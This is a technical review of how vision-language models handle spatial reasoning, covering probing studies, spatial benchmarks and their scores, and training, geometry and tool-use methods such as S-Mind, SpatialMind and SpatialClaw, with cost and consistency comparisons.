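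Each question in MindCube-Tiny, a subset of 1,050 questions, shows two to four views. In one question, four photographs show a coffee table from the front, left, back and right, in that order. The task is to identify what is to the right of the table from the viewpoint of the second photograph, and the answer is a blue bin. The second photograph faces two armchairs, and the third shows the bin beyond the table. If the first camera faced north, the second faced east and the third faced south. South is to the right of someone facing east, so the bin is on the right.

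### Looking for the scene inside a model

Fu and colleagues tested whether models do anything like this internally. They used probes, as in the experiments on left and right, but had them predict three-dimensional positions.

Their first probe tests whether a model combines its views. They froze Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and added a few extra tokens after the images. They trained the extra tokens' inputs and a small readout to recover the point in the room behind each visual token, in coordinates based on the first photograph. A point counted as recovered if the error was at most a quarter of the average point distance in that set of photographs. The probe recovered 60.62% of the points in the first photograph but only 11.23% of those in the others, which a model can place only by working out how the cameras relate.

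The team also ran controls in which the readout had no useful information, for example with grey images or vectors set to zero. The best control recovered 53.79% of the points in the first photograph and 9.06% in the others, presumably because rooms have similar shapes. The model's 60.62% on the first photograph was therefore only about seven percentage points above the control, and its result on the others was about two percentage points above. This is good evidence that the model hardly combines views, but weak evidence that it represents even one view well. Better evidence for that comes from another readout, which gave the correct relation between two objects in a single image for 86.50% of 1,200 questions.

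The second probe tests whether a model's internal scene rotates when the question asks about another viewpoint. The team used single-image questions from the SpinBench benchmark and averaged the results over five open models. When they read the positions of two objects from a model's vectors and rotated the coordinates with their own program, much as in the window example, they got the correct relation in 95.14% of cases. When they read the relation directly in the new viewpoint's coordinates, without this rotation, it was correct in 33.44% of cases at the first mention of the objects in the model's reasoning and 47.15% at the last.

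However, these questions state how the objects are arranged from the camera's viewpoint, so the model could have got the 95.14% from the text. On questions without that statement, the same models averaged about 84%. The relation is still mostly present, and the direct reading is still poor, at about 39% for the first mention.

The models answered about 69% of the questions with the statement correctly, which was better than the direct readings, so they have some way of getting the answer without turning the whole scene. But turning it seems to help. Three versions of Qwen3.5-4B were right on 86% to 99% of the questions where the last reading was already in the new viewpoint's coordinates, and on 42% to 57% of the others, which is near chance.

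Larger models were somewhat better at combining views. With the 27-billion-parameter version, the probe recovered 23.09% of the points in later photographs. Size made little difference to how well the models turned to a named viewpoint. When the scene was decoded after the model had named a viewpoint in its reasoning, accuracy was 30.93% for the smallest model and 34.06% for the largest, where chance is 25%.

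Fu and colleagues could not probe GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 because they had only API access, so it is unclear whether the leading models have the same weakness.

### S-Mind: training a model to carry the scene

The team then tried to train Qwen3.5-4B in the missing abilities. Their method, S-Mind, adds spatial tokens after the images, two for each image and four for the cameras, so four photographs get 2 × 4 + 4 = 12. The vectors at these tokens are meant to represent the whole scene, and the rest of the model can use them as it uses those at any other token.

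Training has three stages:

1. The model sees 16,292 sets of images with known camera positions. From the spatial tokens, a small readout has to recover the 3D point behind every visual token and the position and heading of every camera. The readout gets no image content apart from what the spatial tokens hold, so the model has to put the geometry there.
2. The model learns from 7,500 written solutions. GPT-6 Astra wrote them with the help of a map that the student model never sees. Each sentence except the last starts by naming a viewpoint, such as "From the viewpoint of image 3", and a new run of spatial tokens follows. Training pushes the new tokens to represent the same scene in that viewpoint's coordinates.
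3. The model answers multiple-choice questions and gets a reward for each correct final answer.

In the second stage, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.1\,(L_{\text{scene}} + L_{\text{view}})$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ measures errors in predicting the written solution, $L_{\text{scene}}$ errors in the combined scene, and $L_{\text{view}}$ errors in the turned scene. For $L_{\text{view}}$, the target is the model's own scene after a calculated shift and turn, so this term teaches only the change of viewpoint. When the finished model answers questions, it uses neither the readout nor the geometric targets.

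The table compares S-Mind with the original model and with a version that had similar training but no spatial tokens. The SPAR-Bench and BLINK scores cover only the spatial tasks in those broader tests.

| Model | MindCube-Tiny | SPAR-Bench | BLINK | ViewSpatial | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.29% | 46.17% | 68.25% | 41.58% | 50.57% |
| Trained without spatial tokens | 76.76% | 67.47% | 68.25% | 47.83% | 65.08% |
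| S-Mind | 88.00% | 71.03% | 78.00% | 54.27% | 72.83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 84.19% | 70.17% | 83.00% | 56.97% | 73.58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 83.90% | 71.95% | 84.75% | 56.00% | 74.15% |

S-Mind gained 22.26 points on average. About two thirds of that gain appeared without the spatial tokens, and the tokens and their geometric training added the other 7.75 points. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 gives S-Mind an advantage, because it was trained on MindCube's training questions and the other two ran at low reasoning effort. S-Mind gained 41.71 points on MindCube-Tiny but only 12.69 on ViewSpatial. The team trained each model only once, so the table doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

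The probe results changed more than the scores. After the second stage, a new probe recovered 65.11% of the points in later photographs, and the scene matched the named viewpoint 82.17% of the time. With eight photographs, the probe still recovered 50.52% of the points, compared with 4.88% for the original model.

### Do the answers depend on the spatial tokens?

A high probe score is less surprising here because the team had trained the model to store the information the probe is meant to detect. They therefore intervened while the model was answering. After it had named its last viewpoint, they replaced the token vectors of the turned scene with those of the original scene and left the text unchanged. This changed 9.05% of the answers on MindCube-Tiny, compared with 1.62% for a random change of the same size.

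The effect was larger when no photograph showed the required view. On 187 questions about imagined viewpoints, the replacement changed 20.86% of the answers, and accuracy fell from 80.21% to 68.45%. On questions where the photographs barely overlapped, it changed 28.00% of the answers.

Turning the scene does affect the model's answers, but about nine in ten stayed the same. Removing all the spatial tokens lowered the average over the four benchmarks by only 2.37 points, and the drop on ViewSpatial was 0.07 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that training built the ability into the rest of the model. This is plausible, since the model with its tokens removed still beat the version that had never had them. The written reasoning may also account for much of the performance, because it already gives each object's position from each viewpoint.

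The ablations suggest that combining the views matters more than turning the scene, at least on MindCube-Tiny. Training with spatial tokens but no geometric targets changed scores by at most 1.24 points. Adding targets for the combined scene raised MindCube-Tiny accuracy from 74.00% to 81.81%, and also adding targets for the turned scene raised it only to 82.29%. On 274 questions with two photographs, accuracy rose from 56.57% to 94.89% with the combined scene alone. On these questions, the models trained without geometry consistently placed the second camera on the mirrored side.

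Another check used a plain instruction to take image 1 or image 2 as the reference. The team tested pairs of objects whose front-back order reverses between the two images, reading the order from the vectors at the objects' names. In real rooms, both readings were correct for 19.72% of the pairs with the original model and 38.10% with S-Mind, so most pairs were still wrong in at least one view.

### A model at 84% and 57%

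GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 84% on MindCube-Tiny but only 56% to 57% on ViewSpatial. The change of viewpoint doesn't seem to explain the lower ViewSpatial scores, because both models did worse from the camera's viewpoint, which should need no change, than from a pictured person's. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.16% from the camera's viewpoint and 60.55% from the person's, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.49% and 61.19%.

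All six general models in the comparison scored between 54.76% and 57.88% on ViewSpatial, although their MindCube-Tiny scores ranged from 67.90% to 90.57%. The narrow range on ViewSpatial suggests a common limit. The models could share a weakness, or some of the reference answers could depend on, for example, where "left" ends and "front-left" begins. A human score on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

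### Floor plans and maps

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws a floor plan. It does this for 50 apartments in turn and can keep notes between them. A random plan would score 0 and a perfect plan would score 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497.

Before that adjustment, half of the score comes from the overlap between the real and drawn connections between rooms. This overlap is the number of connections that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in at least one. If an apartment has six connections and a model draws six, four of them correct, the overlap is 4/8 = 0.5. Most of the rest depends on how many doors and rooms there are and how densely the rooms connect. Orientation counts for 5%, and the scoring accepts a plan that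 is rotated or mirrored as a whole.

A model can therefore match people here without telling left from right. If it mirrored the entire plan, putting the window from the coordinate example on the wrong side of every room, its score would not drop. The comparison with people is also imprecise, because they drew only 12 of the apartments.

ReconSpatial tests geometry more strictly. The model gets several photographs and a list of objects, each marked in one of the photographs, and must give a 3D box for every object, with its heading and its centre and size in metres. Wu and colleagues score the result in two ways. The layout score covers which objects are neighbours, the overall shape of the arrangement, and the order of objects from left to right, front to back and bottom to top. The metric score covers placement relative to the first camera, how well the boxes overlap, and scale, where a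 reconstruction with every distance doubled gets zero.

GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4% on layout and 58.7% on metric accuracy. All 18 models scored higher on layout than on metric accuracy in indoor, tabletop and outdoor scenes. The two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning. In one room, Qwen3.8-Max scored 75.7% on layout and 5.3% on metric accuracy, and it placed objects an average of 1.82 metres from their correct positions.

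These errors make it hard to plan a path. The team asked models for a route to a target that avoids obstacles, first from the photographs, then with the model's own 3D map, and then with the correct map. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of cases from the photographs, 35.5% with its own map and 97.1% with the correct map. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 15.6%, 15.6% and 85.3%. Both models could therefore plan a route well enough when they had the right geometry.

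Models are much better at recognising a correct layout than at producing one. Given the photographs, four models had to choose between a drawing of the true layout and one with the objects rearranged, and they were right at least 95.0% of the time. But when GPT-5.6 Sol was shown a drawing of its own reconstruction and tried to improve the reconstruction, its metric score stayed about the same. A model may need to find only one mismatch to choose between two layouts, but to correct a layout it has to work out new positions, sizes and headings for many objects at once.

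### When one view is not enough

Several photographs don't always require a model to combine them. Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, show this with counting. If one photograph shows three chairs, another shows four, and two chairs appear in both, the room has

$$3 + 4 - 2 = 5$$

chairs. Taking the larger count gives four, and adding the counts gives seven. The correct answer requires recognising which chairs are the same. If both photographs show the same chairs, taking the larger count is enough.

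Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in 81.5% of cases when both photographs showed the same objects and in 50.0% when each showed some objects that the other didn't. GPT-5.5 scored 70.0% and 38.5%. All twelve models did worse on the second kind of scene, though it may also be harder for other reasons, such as having more objects.

GPT-5.5 did far better, at 92.7%, when asked which of two objects was nearer to a third. These questions have only two possible answers, and common sense about rooms may help with some, since a pillow is usually nearer to the bed than to the door.

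Suhas and colleagues also used an image generator to add something to one of two photographs. The photographs then contradict each other if the other one shows the same spot without the addition, but not if that spot is out of view. All twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7% at judging whether a pair was contradictory, where chance is 50%. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

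### Same Space or Not

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, made a harder version of this task and tested a newer model. Each of their 1,000 questions shows four views of a computer-generated room. Three show the same room, and in the fourth something has changed. The model has to say which view doesn't fit, and chance is 25%. People chose correctly 83.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7%. The kind of change made a large difference:

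| What changed | GPT-6 Astra Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects swapped places | 92.08% | 97.03% |
| An object's identity, shape or appearance | 83.17% | 97.03% |
| The whole room was mirrored | 64.36% | 95.05% |
| An object disappeared | 61.39% | 98.02% |
| An object moved | 27.20% | 71.60% |
| An object rotated | 7.23% | 76.01% |

Rotations and moves make up almost 60% of the questions. If all six kinds of question counted equally, GPT-6 Astra Pro would average about 56% and people about 89%, so the overall gap depends partly on how many questions there are of each kind. Equal weighting would not change the gap on rotations. A chair seen from another side looks turned even if it hasn't moved, so a model has to compare the direction the chair faces with the walls or furniture around it.

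A score of 7.23% is far below chance, so something drew the model towards wrong answers. The designers included unchanged views that look different because an object is hidden, out of the frame or seen from an unusual side. In a development study with 100 questions, models chose these views much more often than other unchanged views. When the designers replaced them with a clear front view, GPT-6 Astra Pro found every removed or swapped object, and its accuracy on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. The designers had used earlier models' errors to choose the misleading views, so the scores measure performance on cases selected to be difficult.

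Cao and colleagues also had people check the explanations. Across six models, 29.5% of the correct choices lacked sufficient valid evidence. GPT-6 Astra Pro's score falls to 34.9% when only well-supported answers are counted.

On a separate set of 100 questions, giving the model the true camera positions raised accuracy from 24% to 61%. This fits the S-Mind results, where learning to relate the cameras accounted for most of the gain from geometry.

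### Why the results diverge

The human-level floor plans and the 7.23% on rotated objects are compatible, because the tasks need different amounts of geometry. A floor plan needs to show which rooms connect, and turning a chair by 45 degrees doesn't change it. About 20 photographs also give an agent several chances to see each doorway, whereas *Same Space or Not* gives a model only four views, one of which is false.

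MindCube lies in between. In questions like the one about the coffee table, the cameras line up with the walls, so a model can answer correctly by working out which of four sides an object is on. It doesn't need to know that a chair has turned by 30 degrees or that a table is 1.8 metres from where it should be. Models of late 2026 are fairly good at coarse layout and much worse at exact position and heading. A model's score on a benchmark depends largely on which of these the benchmark tests, and on how many misleading views it contains.

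Human scores differ just as much in what they mean. People scored 0.586 for their floor plans, so a model could match them and still get a lot wrong. They answered five out of six questions correctly on *Same Space or Not*.

### Predicting a change

In SpaceCast-Bench, a model sees a real room, reads that something in it will change, and answers a question about the result, which no image shows. For example, sliding a book also moves a cup resting on it, so the model has to keep track of which objects rest on others. The 3,862 questions cover direction, distance, visibility and attachments of this kind. People scored 87.2%, the best of 21 models scored 58.0%, and random guessing scored 25.9%.

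The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which now has successors, scored about 67% when nothing changed, 45.3% when one object moved, turned or disappeared, and 69.4% when the whole room rotated. The comparison is rough because the three groups contain different kinds of question. Still, rotating the whole room is mathematically the same as turning the viewer the other way, and one rule covers every object. Moving a single object means updating that object and whatever it carries while leaving the rest of the room in place.

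The frame of reference also affected the results. Averaged over the three groups, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 58.4% on directions in a fixed frame for the room, 53.9% from the camera's standpoint and 48.3% from an object's. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scored 38.7%, 38.5% and 24.0%, so it was no better than guessing when it had to use an object's own front and back.

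## Improving spatial reasoning with data, geometry and tools

Developers have tried three main ways to correct these weaknesses in judging depth, viewpoint and exact position. They train a model on many more spatial questions, give it the output of a network that reconstructs scenes in 3D, or let it gather more evidence while it answers.

| Approach | What the model receives | What training changes | Extra work for each question |
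| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial training data | Images and question | The VLM | None |
| Added geometry | Also features from a reconstruction network | The language model and its link to the network | One pass through the network |
| Work at answer time | Also crops, measurements or simulated views | Usually nothing | Several model and tool calls |

### Making questions from depth maps and scans

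Writing spatial questions by hand is slow, and people can't read exact distances off a photograph, so programs generate most of the training data. SpatialVLM (2024) was an early model trained this way, as *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) describes.

A program of this kind can start from a depth map, which gives an estimated distance for every pixel. If the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, a point that appears $u$ pixels to the right of the image's centre at depth $Z$ lies

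$$X = \frac{u\,Z}{f}$$

metres to the right of the camera's axis. Suppose $f$ is 1,000. A mug 200 pixels right of centre and 2 metres deep is 0.4 metres to the right, and a kettle 100 pixels left of centre and 3 metres deep is 0.3 metres to the left. If they stand at the same height, they are √(0.7² + 1²) ≈ 1.2 metres apart. The program can now fill in the template "How far is the mug from the kettle?" with the answer "1.2 metres", and the same numbers show which object is nearer and which is farther left.

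Any error in the estimated depth ends up in the training answer. Object names can also be ambiguous, such as "the mug" when an image shows two. *SpatialRGPT* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by letting questions refer to marked regions of the image. Its pipeline first records the objects and their relations in a graph, then uses templates and a language model to turn the graph into questions.

Later datasets often draw on 3D scans of real rooms in which people have already marked the objects. *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of video models on VSI-590K (about 590,000 spatial examples) and raised their scores on VSI-Bench by more than 30 points. *SpatialLadder* (2025) used only 26,610 examples but trained its model in stages, starting with locating objects and ending with reinforcement learning. The model improved by an average of 23.4% overall and 7.2% on benchmarks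 outside the training domain.

The main weakness of this approach is poor transfer to other benchmarks. The scores below are from *WorldMind* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), except those for ReVSI, a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, which are from *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | MMSI-Bench | MindCube-Tiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 57.4 | 49.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 |
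| Cambrian-S-7B (spatial data) | 67.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 37.1 |
| VLM-3R-7B (added geometry) | 60.9 | 50.1 | 31.7 | 35.1 |

Cambrian-S leads the general model by ten points on VSI-Bench. On ReVSI, which has the same kinds of question, the lead disappears, and on the other two benchmarks Cambrian-S scores lower. The three models started from different base models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the spatial data on any one of them. But the results fit the finding by Brown and colleagues that a model can raise its VSI-Bench score by learning the patterns in the questions.

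In a cleaner comparison from the S-Mind study, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions and written solutions from MindCube and two other sources, without any spatial tokens. Accuracy rose from 49.90% to 80.19% on MindCube-Tiny but fell from 73.50% to 66.00% on BLINK's spatial tasks. Transfer was also narrow in Sophon, where training on one kind of grid often helped little with another.

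Yang and colleagues doubt that more data of this kind is enough. They built VSI-Super, which joins room tours into videos of up to four hours and includes tasks such as counting the chairs across all the rooms. Cambrian-S did poorly. They then added a component that predicts the next frame and treats a large prediction error as a sign that something new has begun. With this component, the model beat the leading commercial models of the time.

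*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) argues that this method exploits the fact that the tour in the test never returns to a room. As a check, it proposes playing the same video up to five times in a row, which shouldn't change the number of different chairs. It also reports that a program with no language model or long-term memory nearly solves the other half of VSI-Super by looking at each frame separately. The critique doesn't undermine the finding that Cambrian-S fails on long videos, but it does make the improved scores poor evidence of a better sense of space.

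### Adding a reconstruction network

A second group of models gets geometry from a separate network. VGGT, the most common choice, estimates depth and camera positions from a set of ordinary photographs in one pass. The VLM normally receives the network's internal vectors rather than a finished 3D model, and can combine them with its own visual tokens.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialMind*, take vectors from three depths of VGGT. The early ones respond to edges and jumps in depth, and the late ones to the overall layout. At each of three places in the language model, a small gating network reads the question and the scene and chooses three weights that add up to 1. The visual tokens $V$ then become

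$$V' = V + w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2 + w_3 Z_3$$

where $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are the early, middle and late vectors, converted to the language model's format. VGGT itself stays unchanged, so training only has to teach the VLM to use its output.

The team trained several versions of Qwen3.5-4B on the same data, which separates the effect of the geometry from that of the questions. SpatialStack is an earlier design with a fixed link between the layers of VGGT and those of the language model.

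| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | VSI-Bench | SPAR-Bench | MindCube | BLINK | SQA3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50.1 | 39.8 | 48.7 | 29.5 | 48.1 |
| With spatial data | 66.5 | 68.5 | 78.9 | 57.9 | 62.9 |
| With data and SpatialStack's geometry | 69.6 | 69.7 | 94.5 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| With data and SpatialMind's geometry | 71.5 | 70.0 | 94.6 | 54.3 | 62.2 |

The data accounted for 16.4 of the 21.4 points gained on VSI-Bench, and the geometry for the other 5.0. The geometry added almost 16 points on MindCube but lowered the BLINK score. The original model's 29.5% on BLINK is suspiciously low, since Fu and colleagues measured 68.25% for the same model on BLINK's spatial tasks. Part of the apparent gain from the data may come from the model learning the expected answer format.

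On VSI-Bench, geometry raised accuracy on relative direction from 79.7% to 91.8% and the score on absolute distance from 52.6 to 65.0. The score on object size stayed at about 77; a model can often guess size from the kind of object.

In *SpatialDuet*, Tran (2026) found the same division between two small models with different training. Cambrian-S-3B, trained on data alone, scored higher on object size (67.6% to 61.7%), while the 4-billion-parameter SpatialStack scored higher on relative direction (70.5% to 62.6%). Tran therefore combined their answers, weighting each model by its score on that type of question in a development set.

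Tran raised the score of Cambrian-S-3B from 57.41% to 61.74% without changing any weights, by using 128 evenly spaced video frames, choosing among several sampled numerical answers, and correcting the model's tendency to overestimate room areas by about 20%. This 4.33-point gain is nearly as large as the 5.0 points that SpatialMind's geometry added on the full VSI-Bench. Small differences between models from different papers may therefore come from how each team ran them.

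### Letting the model measure

The simplest extra step at answer time is to re-examine the image. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate an image while reasoning. Enlarging can make fine detail easier to see, as with the striped shoe in *ResVision*. But a crop adds no information about depth, and it can remove objects needed to answer a question about layout.

Other systems let the model write code. VisProg and ViperGPT (2023) wrote a complete program and then ran it, so they couldn't revise the program based on intermediate results. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) has the model write one short piece of Python at a time. The code can call Depth Anything 3, which reconstructs the scene and the camera positions, and SAM 3, which outlines named objects. Results stay in memory between steps, and the model receives the printed numbers and any plots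 before it writes the next piece.

With Gemma 4-31B, SpatialClaw averaged 59.9% over 20 benchmarks, 11.2 points more than an earlier tool-using system. The gains over the same model without tools are uneven. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the tools raised the SPAR-Bench score by 8.9 points, left the ViewSpatial score unchanged and lowered the SpatialTree score by 5.1 points.

S-Agent 2.0 gives an ordinary coding agent similar tools, which it runs as commands. One command reconstructs the scene, another outlines objects, and others report distances, directions or camera movement. The agent can also add things to the reconstruction, such as an imagined observer by the sofa, or delete an outline it finds to be wrong. Each command returns its result as both numbers and a sentence.

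An MMSI-Bench question that both systems attempted with Gemini 3.8 Flash illustrates the difference. The systems had to use two images taken from a moving vehicle on a road to determine which way the camera was moving, where forward means the direction the camera faces. The correct answer is backward.

S-Agent 2.0 needed two commands. The first reconstructed the scene and placed both cameras in it. The second compared the cameras and reported that the camera had moved 10.85 metres backward, 0.28 metres to its left and 0.74 metres down, and had barely turned. The agent answered "backward".

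SpatialClaw measured the same thing in its first step. In the coordinates of its reconstruction, the camera moved by about (−0.41, −0.35, 11.62) metres and faced along (0, 0, −1). The movement in the facing direction is therefore

$$(-0.41)(0) + (-0.35)(0) + (11.62)(-1) = -11.62$$

metres, and the minus sign means backward. The model then asked a separate session to judge from the images, and that session said the road markings were getting larger, so the camera was moving forward. The model began to doubt its sign, looked at the images again, noticed that an arrow on the road had disappeared below the frame, and answered "forward".

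Gong and colleagues chose this example because their system got it right. Its reply also included an instruction to copy the conclusion and not to re-estimate the camera's motion from the images. That prevents the mistake SpatialClaw made, but it would also make the agent accept a faulty reconstruction. The toolkit also can't correct a measurement that the agent sets up wrongly. Some of the remaining errors occur because the agent places an imagined observer facing the wrong way, which makes the left and right answers wrong even though the calculation is correct.

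The team compared each system with the same model and agent without the 3D tools:

| System and model | MMSI-Bench, without tools | With tools | ReVSI, without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpatialClaw, Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| S-Agent 2.0, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.6 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 82.3 |
| SpatialClaw, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| S-Agent 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.9 | 74.1 | 80.9 | 90.5 |

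The tools clearly help both models, but it's less clear why S-Agent 2.0 does better than SpatialClaw. The paper attributes SpatialClaw's failures mostly to misread or unused measurements, yet removing the explanatory sentences from S-Agent 2.0 lowered its score by only 1.3 points on MMSI-Bench and 1.2 on ReVSI. Giving SpatialClaw the same readouts raised its scores by 0.3 and 1.0 points. Removing S-Agent 2.0's ability to add and delete objects lowered its scores much more, by 8.8 and 5.9 points.

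S-Agent 2.0's performance also depends on the coding agent it runs in. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 82.3 on ReVSI in OpenHands, 79.1 in Claude Code and 76.6 in Codex. The Codex score is only 2.1 points above SpatialClaw's.

### Stored experience and simulated views

*SpatialBrain* (Zhou, Gong et al., 2026) lets an agent learn from earlier questions that a certain tool tends to fail on a certain kind of problem, without changing the model's weights. After each block of questions, the system stores which tools it used, under what conditions, and whether the steps ran properly. It discards the answers and coordinates, which would be useless in another room, and has no access to the reference answers.

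With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpatialBrain raised the average over five benchmarks from 67.5% to 72.6%. About four fifths of that gain came from MindCube, where accuracy rose from 67.2% to 87.6%. The gains on the other four benchmarks ranged from zero to 3.3 points.

These figures compare the whole system, including its 3D tools and a ready-made set of procedures, with direct answers. To measure the value of experience, Zhou and colleagues would have had to run the same system with its records frozen at the start. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a general improvement from experience.

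WorldMind gives its VLM predicted views of a scene from new camera positions. The VLM specifies a camera movement, such as a turn to the right, and a second network trained to generate new views predicts the result. Earlier systems turned this prediction into an image, which the VLM then had to encode again. WorldMind instead passes the second network's internal vectors to the VLM.

Training rewards each simulated step by

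$$r = c_{\text{action}} \times c_{\text{state}} \times \Delta V$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in the estimated probability of reaching the right answer, $c_{\text{action}}$ measures whether the camera moved as the model intended, and $c_{\text{state}}$ measures how well the simulated view matches the true one. If a step raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and the two checks give 0.9 and 0.8, the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. A movement in the wrong direction earns nothing if $c_{\text{action}}$ is zero, even if the model becomes more confident of the right answer.

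A small experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B compares ways to spend the extra computation:

| Version | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 57.4 | 29.4 | 40.9 |
| More written reasoning | 55.9 | 29.7 | 40.7 |
| Simulated pictures | 63.4 | 33.6 | 48.4 |
| Simulated internal vectors | 65.2 | 36.2 | 48.5 |

Simulated views improved performance, but generating more text didn't. Ordinary pictures provided most of the benefit, and passing on the internal vectors added 1.5 points on average. The full system scored 71.1, 43.4 and 59.2, but its training included VSI-590K and other spatial data, so those scores don't measure the effect of simulation alone.

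A simulated view is also a prediction. If a cupboard hides the far side of a table, the network has to generate what might be there. A measurement from a reconstruction can be wrong too, but it is based on something a camera recorded.

### What the extra work costs

Fu and colleagues timed SpatialClaw and S-Mind on the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on one H100 GPU that worked on eight questions at once.

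| Benchmark and system | Model calls | Tool calls | Seconds per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MindCube-Tiny, SpatialClaw | 7.74 | 4.68 | 111.74 | 56.95% |
| MindCube-Tiny, S-Mind | 1 | 0 | 1.38 | 88.00% |
| ViewSpatial, SpatialClaw | 6.32 | 3.74 | 100.75 | 46.71% |
| ViewSpatial, S-Mind | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 55.88% |

At these rates, SpatialClaw takes almost four hours to answer 1,000 MindCube questions, while S-Mind takes about three minutes. SpatialClaw's delay of nearly two minutes makes it too slow for a robot that has to react, at least in this configuration.

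The accuracy comparison favours S-Mind because it was trained on MindCube's training questions, while SpatialClaw used the model without further training. A 4-billion-parameter model is also weak at writing code. With Qwen3.8-27B, SpatialClaw reached 83.2% on MindCube in Gong and colleagues' tests.

A developer trains a model only once, but training SpatialMind's smaller version took about 45 hours on eight GPUs. SpatialClaw would use as much GPU time answering about 93,000 questions like those in the table, ignoring the difference between GPU types. Tools may still use less GPU time overall for occasional questions about unfamiliar scenes, but training soon saves GPU time for a product that answers the same kinds of question all day.

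### Scale or explicit geometry?

Some researchers expect general models to acquire spatial skill as they grow, while others think models need explicit geometry. OpenAI's recent models are the best evidence for the first view. Gong and colleagues compared these models without giving them 3D tools. On MMSI-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 41.9%, GPT-5.6 53.2% and GPT-6 71.0%. On ReVSI, they scored 54.0, 72.0 and 84.2, respectively.

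GPT-6 is now well ahead of the older specialised models. On ReVSI, Cambrian-S-7B and VLM-3R-7B score about 50. On the four benchmarks in the S-Mind study, GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.58%, while the best spatial model released by another team reached 54.92%. Tencent's general model Hy4 averaged 77.39%, more than either version of S-Mind. Still, S-Mind roughly matches a leading commercial model, which is an achievement because these specialised models have only 3 to 9 billion parameters.

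Specialised models may keep their lead on the benchmarks they trained for. SpatialMind scores 71.5 on VSI-Bench, 15 points above Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best general commercial model in that comparison. But the comparison does not include GPT-6, and Cambrian-S shows that a lead on VSI-Bench can carry over poorly to other benchmarks.

It is unclear whether scale caused the rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6, because OpenAI hasn't published the models' training data, which may include large amounts of generated spatial data. In the open Qwen3.5 series, where the sizes are known, going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters raised the four-benchmark average from 38.90% to 56.94%. Spatial training alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 65.08%. Size made little difference on MindCube questions with only two photographs, where all five models scored between 35.77% and 41.61%.

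Tools also help stronger models. S-Agent 2.0's toolkit raised scores on ReVSI by 20.5 points with Qwen3.8-27B and by 9.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had fewer points left to gain. The toolkit recovered 54% of the points Qwen had missed and 50% of those Gemini had missed. On MMSI-Bench, the shares were 29% and 30%. The share that SpatialClaw recovered on ReVSI fell from 34% to 12%, however, so the benefit depends on how well the model can use the tools.

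Gemini 3.8 Flash with tools outscored GPT-6 without them by 3.1 points on MMSI-Bench and 6.3 on ReVSI. GPT-6 still did better on some kinds of question, including those about camera motion. The team didn't run GPT-6 with the toolkit, so we don't know how much measurement would help the strongest model. It would probably help somewhat, because GPT-6 Astra planned far better routes on ReconSpatial when it had the correct 3D map.

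The evidence favours explicit geometry, but S-Mind shows that a model may need it only during training. Tools seem most useful for exact distances and unfamiliar scenes, where a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

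## How often and how consistently current models are right

Two models can both score 90% on a benchmark but differ in consistency. One may get the same tenth of the questions wrong on every run, while the other gets each question right nine times out of ten. The first model's errors are predictable once somebody has found them, but the second can fail on a question it has just answered correctly. A tester has to ask each question several times to tell the two models apart.

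### Right once or right every time

Suppose a model tries a question $n$ times and is right $c$ times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries, picked at random from the $n$, is right. Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ are right. If $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ tries out of $n$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

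With six tries and $k = 4$, there are 15 ways to pick four tries. If the model was right five times, every pick includes a right one, so pass@4 is 1. Five of the 15 picks leave out the wrong try, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

| Right tries out of six | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
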